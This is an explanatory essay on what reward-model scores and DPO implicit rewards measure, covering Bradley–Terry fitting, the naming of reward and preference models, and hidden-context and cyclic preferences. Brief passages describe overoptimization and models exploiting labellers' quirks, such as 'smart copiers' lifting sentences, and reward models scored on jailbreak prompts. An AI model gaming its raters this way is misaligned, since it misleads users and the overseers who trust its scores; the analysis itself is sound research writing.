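# Do reward-model scores and implicit DPO rewards measure human approval?

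## How human comparisons become a number

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the response's score. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At that point it is good at continuing a passage but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further, in stages together called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three: imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. Reward models are used mainly in the second stage.

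In the best-known version of that stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons in which a person picks one response over another, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to write responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still yields a number for every response, the implicit reward, which anyone with access to the model can compute from how far training has shifted the probability it gives that response. People often describe both reward-model scores and implicit rewards as measures of what humans prefer or approve of.

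### What a labeller's click records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal a parking ticket in a town where the limit is 14 days. Response A is confident and neatly laid out, but gives the limit as 28 days. Response B gives the correct limit in a clumsy, hedging paragraph. A labeller, a person who compares or rates responses for training data, reads both without looking up the town's rules and picks A.

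For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank responses, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all the pairs it contained, 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

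Besides comparisons, developers could ask for demonstrations, numerical ratings or written critiques, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. The case for comparisons is practical. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such ratings on synthetic tasks.

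A single comparison carries little information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that people could not compare. For text, some developers ask labellers how much better the preferred response is, but Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* that the most common practice is to reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

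The parking question is therefore reduced to a prompt, response A marked as chosen, and response B marked as rejected. Researchers call this a preference pair. It does not record whether the labeller liked A a lot or a little, whether both responses were poor, or whether anyone checked the 28 days. The label may not come from a person. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

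### From pairs to scores

To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the scores. The usual one goes back to a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the margin is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model predicts that a labeller picks A about 73% of the time. A margin of zero gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give 73% again, since only the difference enters the formula.

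Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of how often one player beats the other. The margin is the log odds of the choice, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say they train their reward model to predict the log odds that their labellers will judge a summary to be the better one. One can use the formula without believing that people carry such scores in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as a convenient way to turn comparisons into a trainable objective and doesn't claim that human values are literally single numbers. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired labeller can misclick even when the margin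 is very wide.

Fitting the network means finding scores under which the recorded choices look likely. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and adjusts the network to make the average loss smaller. When the two responses have equal scores the loss is log 2, about 0.693, and it falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead, as *OR Else* (2026) spells out. With A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the labeller's click on A costs 0.31. A click on B would have cost 1.31, and would have pulled the two scores towards each other much harder than the click on A pushes them apart.

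If 100 labellers compare the same pair, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest at a margin of almost exactly 1.0. The loss thus pulls the margin towards the value that matches the split in the vote. Developers rarely have close to 100 votes on a pair. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent only 5% of their queries to more than one labeller. The network therefore has to estimate the likely split from how people chose on similar pairs.

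A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The final layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model instead has a small linear layer that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, so the entire response gets a single score.

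Reward models vary widely in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. *OR Else*, which used a reward model only to test a training algorithm, kept a 1-billion-parameter model fixed and trained about a million added parameters on 8,000 pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and made a single pass through the human preference data.

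The loss depends only on margins, so training does not set the zero of the scale and developers can choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries in their dataset, while Ziegler and colleagues fixed both the average and the spread. A response with a positive InstructGPT score therefore scored higher than the average labeller-written answer, but it is not necessarily good.

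### Training and selecting with the score

Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm (for years usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model takes the place of human labellers in this loop. Once trained on human rankings for a few tens of thousands of prompts, it can score as many new responses as the developer wants to generate.

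Developers seldom let the policy chase the score alone. They keep a fixed copy of the language model from which training started, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

score(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In one set of experiments Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set β to 0.05. At that value, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model pays a penalty of about 0.35, roughly a third of the margin between the two parking answers.

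Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues add that in their experiments on text with a positive tone, optimizing the reward without any constraint would have produced incoherent writing. These reasons reflect a concern about overoptimization, which is training or selecting so hard for a high score that the quality the score was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

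A developer can also use the score without any training, by sampling N responses to the same prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues tried it with 113 reward models, using each to pick among 16 candidate answers. Picking the best of 16 shifts the outputs away from the reference model, though not by much. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 samples.

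Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt, so doubling every score would not change which response it chooses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the margins relative to the penalty, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

### The implicit reward

DPO has no scoring network. The implicit reward of a response is

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

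which is the penalty term from the previous formula, now read as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving for the policy that would be optimal under the penalized objective and then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy. Training uses the same loss as before, with implicit rewards in place of scores.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and training on the parking pair has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. Their implicit rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07, a margin of 0.14. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this margin into a 53% chance that a labeller picks A. More training on the same pair would raise that figure.

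### Three readings of the number

On the most modest interpretation, reward-model scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B predict that labellers like those in the training data, working in the same way, would pick A about 73 times in 100. If so, the higher-scored response should win most of the time on pairs the network has never seen, and at the predicted rate. Across all pairs with a margin of 1.0, for example, labellers should choose it about 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by this sort of test, together with their effect on the systems trained with them, and warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. The scores can predict labellers' choices accurately even if A is incorrect or poor, provided labellers keep falling for the confident answer.

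Treating the score as a level of approval is a bigger claim. It assumes that the score measures how much people like a response on a scale that holds across prompts, so that 2.0 for an answer about parking and 2.0 for a wedding toast mean equal liking. Choices within a prompt do not establish this. Suppose labellers rate parking answers A and B at 4 and 3 out of seven, and two wedding toasts at 7 and 6, but split 73 to 27 on both pairs. Both splits imply the same score margin, and no vote in the data ranks the toasts above the parking answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected quality ratings from 1 to 7, but used them to evaluate finished models; the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

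Even within a single prompt, the margin between two answers' scores can be too large to plausibly reflect how much more people like one than the other. Malik and colleagues test for this with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. "Red" and "green" should score close together, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Passing this test doesn't show that a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts, but the scores of a model that fails it are a poor scale of approval.

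On the strongest reading, approval means informed approval, which people would still give after checking the response and thinking about it. The margin for the parking pair has the wrong sign for this reading, because almost anyone who learned that the limit is 14 days would rather have had B. A score could track informed approval if labellers had the time and knowledge to check what they read, or if the network had learned to value accuracy from other pairs where they did. Testing this requires judgements that people make after checking the responses, which ordinary preference data seldom contain.

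Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best summaries of articles and to penalize inaccuracy. Some labellers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the trained models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers did not take this as proof of quality. They warn that testing a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it can show that it fits their judgements, but not that those judgements capture what matters, and that the training itself rewards a model for exploiting quirks in how labellers work.

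## What developers call these scores and what they say they measure

Researchers have given the scoring network several names since 2017, though they have hardly changed how they train it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call it a preference model, and Ouyang and colleagues call it a reward model, but both groups train it with the same loss. The names matter because readers, and sometimes the researchers themselves, take them to describe what the score measures.

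### The names in order

Christiano and colleagues called their network a "reward predictor", and in most of their experiments there was a real reward to predict. The Atari games and simulated robot tasks they used already had one, such as the points in a game. The researchers hid it from the program learning the task and could check the results against it.

But the network learned from people's choices, which could differ from the hidden reward. The researchers told contractors to prefer clips in which Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stood upright. Training on their choices worked better than training on artificial choices that followed the task's own reward exactly. In another experiment, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, so the network could only predict which clip a person would pick. Christiano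 and colleagues wrote that one can interpret the estimated reward as a "preference-predictor" if one views it as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The term "preference model" sounds closer to the evidence, since labellers do express preferences. Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built theirs by giving a language model a "value head", an output layer that produces a single "score" for each text. They say that higher scores indicate more desirable texts, and add in a footnote that the scores could serve as reward signals for reinforcement learning.

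But the same researchers also used the name "preference model" where nobody had expressed a preference. For one dataset, they collected about 500,000 Python functions from public code repositories, had several language models write new versions, and ran the original code's tests on them. They paired versions that passed with versions that failed. The researchers acknowledged that predicting directly whether each version is correct would be better for code, but they kept the pairwise format so that one design could serve for every task. They took other pairs from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. "Preference model" therefore refers to the format of the data, pairs of texts in which one counts as better, regardless of who or what decided which.

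A preference model predicts people's choices, and its score becomes a reward only when a developer decides to use it as one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, did this for reinforcement learning. The researchers say there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had.

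Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called the network they used to train InstructGPT a "reward model". They trained it "to predict which model output our labelers would prefer" and used its output as the reward. They said these preferences were those of a specific group, mostly labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labellers were paid and followed written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions about hard cases, so the labellers' choices partly reflect what the researchers wanted.

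The researchers also changed the instructions between stages, asking labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A labeller who followed both instructions correctly could choose different responses from the same pair. A reward model trained on the first set of choices may therefore not predict the second, even if the labellers' own tastes stay the same.

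Some networks of this kind are trained without data on human choices. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained "value models" on worked solutions to maths problems. They labelled every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. If 100 sampled solutions begin with the same two steps and 30 of them reach the correct answer, the network's average squared error is smallest when it outputs 0.30 after the second step. Its output therefore estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer. Yu and colleagues used these estimates to decide which partial solutions to continue. This raised the success rate from 11% to 78.7% in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers.

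Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their DPO paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", referring to the implicit reward. They also assume that labellers' preferences come from a "latent reward model" that nobody else can observe. They therefore use "reward model" for both a network and whatever goes on in the labellers whose choices the network fits.

### Three meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward expected from that point onwards. Suppose a chatbot has written half a reply to the parking question. If the finished reply is equally likely to score 2.0 or 1.0, the value of the unfinished reply is 1.5, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model. PPO trains a network called the value function to predict this value. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started the value function with the reward model's learned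 weights, although the reward model scores finished responses and the value function predicts the reward from unfinished ones.

The word "value" in "value head" means only that this part of the network outputs a number. In the preference models of Askell and colleagues, the value head scores a completed text, so it doesn't forecast future reward.

"Values" can also mean the things people care about. Askell and colleagues describe their goal as an assistant "aligned with human values, meaning that it is helpful, honest, and harmless", but a later footnote on reinforcement learning uses "values" for the output numbers. A specialist can tell from context which meaning is intended, but a newcomer could easily take the title *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* for a claim about ethics.

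Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the "overloading of the term 'value'" complicates the research literature. The technical usage goes back to the Bellman equation, published in the 1950s, which computes expected reward step by step. Human values usually mean moral or ethical principles, and technical papers seldom define them. Moving between "reward" and "value" can be legitimate. Yu and colleagues show that a single network's output is a reward when the final answer has already been written and a value when it hasn't. They call their training method "secretly a value model".

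None of these papers argues that a value head measures human values because of its name. Treating preferences as evidence of values is riskier. Christiano and colleagues end a paper about video clips by hoping that powerful systems can work "in the service of complex human values", and Askell and colleagues name "human preferences and values" as a single goal. Both are reasonable aspirations, but a labeller's choice of the neat parking answer reveals very little about that person's principles. It doesn't even show that they care more about neatness than accuracy, because they may not have noticed the error.

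### The argument for "reward model"

Lambert and colleagues keep the term "reward model", short for "reward models of preference", because developers use the network as an optimization target "rather than an accurate representation of human values". On this view, "reward" describes how the network is used, and any function that returns a number can be used that way, though the results may be poor.

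Their reasons are historical. The word "reward" came from psychologists' work on animal behaviour, where it indicated how good an action was. Control engineers then built methods for maximizing rewards or minimizing costs in systems where success was clearly defined, such as using as little energy as possible. The researchers trace a separate history of attempts to quantify what people want, from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham to modern economics. Scholars still disagree about whether this can be done. RLHF applies the engineers' methods to numbers meant to represent what people want.

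Human preferences don't always behave like an engineer's reward function, which returns the same number whenever the system takes the same action in the same state. People's preferences drift and depend on how the options appear on the screen. They may also shift as a labeller works through a long series of comparisons, even though training treats the comparisons as independent.

Lambert and colleagues separate the premises that the underlying theories state openly from those that developers adopt in practice without stating them. The open ones, which they call assumptions, are that human preferences and goals exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that reward-maximization problems have optimal solutions. The unstated ones, which they call presumptions, are these:

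- Developers can reach optimal solutions in complex environments with a finite amount of data.
- A reward function remains a good target although users' preferences change with time and context.
- Choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values.
- A single model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing what each of them wants.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data that developers collected for training it.
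- RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly.

The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments, so it can't show how much damage any of these presumptions does. It turns them into questions that researchers could investigate, such as whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values. Its printed loss formula swaps the chosen and rejected scores, but the argument doesn't depend on the formula.

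InstructGPT illustrates why the presumption that scores represent many users needs checking. Ouyang and colleagues report that, to save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, although contractors often disagreed. When contractors would disagree about a pair, the recorded preference depends on which of them labelled it. The researchers also note that developers may not want to match the average preference, even if they can measure it accurately. For example, if a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labellers from that group.

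Lambert and colleagues quote a more optimistic view from a 2018 research agenda, in which Jan Leike and colleagues claimed that reward modelling, given enough feedback, was agnostic about ethics and the user's preferences. If so, "reward model" is a neutral label for a model that developers can train on anyone's preferences. Lambert and colleagues answer that whoever builds an application then has to say whose preferences went in and how much weight each received.

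I think their choice of name is defensible but less neutral than it looks.

 

In reinforcement learning, the reward defines success, so a system that earns more of it is doing better by definition. A higher learned score doesn't guarantee better behaviour, though calling the score a "reward" suggests that it does. Lambert and colleagues see this problem in current practice, where "the reward model is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". That standard suits an optimization target but doesn't establish whether the score measures approval, because a score could be a useful training signal without being a good measure of how much people like each response.

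They also considered DPO, then only a few months old. They suggested that removing the separate reward model would make it harder to see how values enter the system, but that fewer training steps might mean fewer opportunities for error.

### Are the names harmless?

All these names are defensible as conventions. Engineers often give ordinary words technical meanings, and nobody takes a language model's sampling "temperature" literally. The formulas fix the meaning, whatever people call the network. Ouyang and colleagues use "reward model" throughout and still tell the reader exactly whose preferences it reflects.

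One can test this defence by replacing the name with a plain description, "predictor of labellers' choices", and checking whether the sentence is still true. Many sentences pass this test. The InstructGPT paper already states the purpose of its reward model in similar terms, and Stiennon and colleagues describe theirs the same way.

Askell and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to preference modelling, because the preference model's "recognition of high-performance behavior" should be closely related to the trained system's ability to achieve it. But a model that predicts labellers' choices recognizes high performance only where the labellers do, and the labeller in the parking example did not.

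In one experiment in the same paper, Askell and colleagues declined to make this inference. They had contractors compare the responses of language models of different sizes, collected about 6,000 comparisons, and fitted a score to each model with the loss they use for preference modelling. The scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers attributed this to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two largest models were equally capable. They treated the scores as a record of what these contractors could notice under these conditions, which is consistent with the plain description.

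The DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues introduces the labellers' latent reward as an assumption but soon calls it the "ground-truth reward function". The phrase is accurate in one of their experiments, where they built preference pairs with a program that rates how positive a film review is, so the true reward was the program's rating. They then explain that the ground-truth reward is unknown in the real world. The name makes it easy to miss that labellers' choices might not follow any single hidden score, in which case there would be no ground-truth reward to know.

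### Wording in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys and textbooks often simplify this further. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes minimizing the DPO loss as training the policy "to satisfy human preferences". Put plainly, the policy learns to fit recorded choices. Training on the parking pair makes the 28-day answer more likely relative to the 14-day answer. That fits the label, but it doesn't help a user who appeals on day 20 and finds that the deadline has passed.

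*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) clearly distinguishes the reward model from the value function, so it avoids the technical confusion over "value". But it describes the reward model as evaluating the "quality" of an output, and DPO as optimizing the policy "based on user preferences". The phrase "user preferences" hides the fact that labellers are often not the users and have to guess what the users want.

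*WorldPM* (2025), a study of training preference models at larger scale, treats the two terms as synonyms: "As it focuses on human preferences, reward modeling is also known as preference modeling". This explanation doesn't fit the preference models that Askell and colleagues trained on code tests. It also ignores the distinction that Lambert and colleagues wanted to keep between a target for training and a representation of what people value.

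Usage also varies in 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* is more careful than the 2025 texts, warning against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) classifies reward models without the vocabulary of values. He groups them with text classifiers and search-ranking systems as "decision models", which turn an input into a decision without writing out an answer. Roitman presents this as one possible way to organize the field, and he used language models as a drafting aid, so the guide is weak evidence of how developers in general talk. His grouping does have the advantage of describing what a reward model does without implying that anyone approves of the result.

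## What the mathematics says a reward-model score can mean

When a reward model gives an odd score, the cause may be too little data or the method itself. Theorists separate the two by assuming unlimited comparisons and a network that can output any scores. If the scores still don't measure something under those conditions, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

### The margin as log odds

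Let p be the share of labellers who choose answer A over answer B, and let m be the margin, A's score minus B's. Over many votes, the average loss is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(m))

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives

m = log( p / (1 − p) )

which is the log odds of choosing A. If 60% of labellers choose A, the margin is 0.41. A 90% share gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. For a single pair the margin therefore has an exact meaning: it is another way of writing the percentage of labellers who choose A.

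With three responses, scores can reproduce the votes only if the vote shares are consistent with one another, because the margins between scores add. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats a third response, C, 73% of the time. Each of those margins is 1.0, so A's score is 2.0 above C's, and the model has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time. If labellers actually choose A over C 75% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all the votes, and training produces scores that fit them only approximately.

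Real preference data is also much sparser than the theory assumes, since a typical response appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural network can still recover the true margins as comparisons accumulate, provided that choices follow a single, smooth reward function. The guarantee is weakest for pairs where labellers nearly always choose the same response. Mistaking a 50% share for 51% puts the margin off by 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% puts it off by 0.7. The sizes of very large margins are therefore the least reliable, even when it is clear which response labellers prefer.

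### A free constant for every prompt

Add 100 to the score of every answer to the parking question, and leave the scores of the wedding toasts alone. No margin within either prompt changes, so the loss doesn't change either. In general, training can't distinguish between

score(x, y) and score(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Developers who shift their scores so that labeller-written answers average zero are choosing one constant for the entire dataset. That still leaves one undetermined constant for every prompt.

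A trained network outputs a definite number for each response. But how high the parking scores are relative to the toast scores depends on the network's starting weights and on how it generalizes from one prompt to another.

This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares responses to the same prompt. It also doesn't change which policy is optimal under the penalized objective, since every response to a prompt gains the same amount. But it matters if a company shows users only replies that score above 1.5, or tracks its chatbot's average score from month to month. The average could rise just because users asked more about weddings and less about parking. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that Bradley–Terry scores give developers no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response.

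### Consistency and strength of feeling

A large margin can mean that labellers feel strongly or just that they agree. Sun and colleagues show why with a simple account of how people choose. Each response has a true worth, u. A labeller perceives that worth plus some error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors have a particular bell-like shape, called a Gumbel distribution, then

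P(A chosen over B) = σ( (u_A − u_B) / b )

where b measures how widely the errors spread. The votes reveal only the ratio, so a model can absorb b into the scores without predicting any choice less accurately.

The missing b is a problem for reading the margin as a difference in approval. Suppose people like A one point more than B on a seven-point scale. Careful labellers with an error spread of 0.5 will choose A 88% of the time, for a margin of 2.0. Hurried labellers with a spread of 2 will choose A 62% of the time, for a margin of 0.5. The second margin is a quarter of the first, even though people like each answer as much as before. A small difference in approval can also produce a large margin. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, almost everyone will choose the clean one, even though nobody cares much about the typo.

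The size of the margin also depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, as in a model that dates to a 1927 paper by Thurstone, a 73% share corresponds to a margin of 0.61 instead of 1.0, and a 99% share to 2.3 instead of 4.6. The margin for a 99% share is then 3.8 times the margin for a 73% share, compared with 4.6 times under Bradley–Terry. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the margin for a 73% share becomes 1.13. Votes on one pair can't show which formula is right, because all three can match any split in the vote, except that the last can't match a nearly unanimous one.

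If everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so no finite margin minimizes it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty for large scores, which makes the margin finite but dependent on the size of the penalty. For a unanimous pair, the margin is about 3.9 with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and about 5.8 with a coefficient of 0.001. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar and colleagues warned in 2023 that DPO can overfit badly when the preferences in its data are deterministic.

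Unanimous votes are common because most pairs in a preference dataset get only one vote. A network that memorized each training pair separately would push the margin on each of these pairs towards infinity. In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training early, and because the network gives similar scores to similar responses, about which labellers have sometimes disagreed.

### When labellers disagree for reasons the model can't see

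So far the labellers have differed only by random error. They may also differ in what they know or want. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such differences "hidden context", a term that covers anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

Suppose the parking question has a third response, C, which just tells the user to look up the limit on the town's website. Of five labellers, three take the answers at face value and rank them A, B, C. The other two look up the rules, find that A's 28 days is wrong, and rank the responses B, C, A, since C at least won't cause anyone to miss the deadline.

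A wins three of five votes against B, or 60%, and the same share against C. B beats C unanimously. A's average win rate against the other two responses is therefore 60%. B's is 70%, the average of 40% and 100%, and C's is 20%.

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, set the slope of the loss to zero for each response in turn. This requires each response's predicted win rates to add up to its actual ones, which are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Let q be the predicted chance that B beats A. A's predicted chance of beating C must then be 0.2 + q, and B's must be 1.4 − q. Because margins add up,

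log odds of q = log odds of (1.4 − q) − log odds of (0.2 + q)

and the solution is q ≈ 0.576. If C's score is 0, A's is 1.24 and B's is 1.55.

| Pair | Labellers' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A against C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B against C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The model matches every average win rate exactly but gets all three pairs wrong. It even ranks B above A, although most labellers prefer A. More votes from the same population wouldn't help, because the calculation already treats these percentages as exact.

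Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning that aggregates preferences, An and Du (2026) note that training objectives follow this rule even when their designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

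Because the rule counts wins against every rival, the order of A and B can depend on C. If labellers had compared only A and B, A would have beaten B by 0.41. If they had compared all three but seen the A–B pair twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would have tied. Ouyang and colleagues used every pair from each ranking, so their data meets the equal-frequency condition within a prompt. In datasets with a single pair per prompt, similar responses the network has seen elsewhere serve as the rivals.

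In the parking example, the rule favours the two labellers who checked, but only because the options included C, which B beat. Labellers could also exploit the rule. If two of the three who preferred A had falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would have dropped to 50% and A would have won. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

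They also show that the fitted order can differ from the order by average utility, meaning how much people benefit from a response on average. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. The average is +3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of users prefer the response that leaves it out, so the reward model gives that response the higher score.

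If the information were instead worth only +2 to low-income users, the average would fall to −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out, but everyone would vote as before. No method that uses only the votes can give the right order in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result that covers every deterministic method of learning scores from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

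They also show that the fitted order matches average utility if labellers' departures from the average are independent from one response to another and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Ordinary carelessness might roughly meet this condition, but the parking labellers' disagreement doesn't, because it is mostly about A. Average utility is not always the better guide, because it gives full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers acknowledge could be dangerous.

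The researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic to test whether hidden context matters in real data. Labellers chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't show which criterion they used. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, and a model trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both halves, whose scores blend two criteria that no labeller was asked to combine, did so for 25.1%. It predicted which response labellers found more helpful with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

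The researchers propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that labellers disagreed about responses like it. When the researchers judged responses by the low end of the range, the better of their two versions scored the harmful reply higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%. They tested the reward models only on choosing between existing replies and didn't train a chatbot with them.

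### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes the votes don't form a ranking. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. Each person is consistent, but the group's preferences go in a circle. Every response wins half of its comparisons on average, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair.

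Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built an alternative, the General Preference Model, that can represent such circles. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. The log odds that A beats B depend on the lengths of their arrows and on the angle from one to the other:

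log odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

where (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the numbers for A and B. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle will each beat the next one round. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the Bradley–Terry margin. In the general model, log odds still describe each pair, but no response has a score of its own.

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of model on four small datasets of circular preferences, with between 216 and 363 instances each. Theirs predicted 100% of the choices correctly, and the Bradley–Terry models between 50.0% and 62.9%. The researchers liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is a little harsh because any ranking of three responses in a circle must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. The highest possible score for a ranking is therefore 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley–Terry results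 were above 61%.

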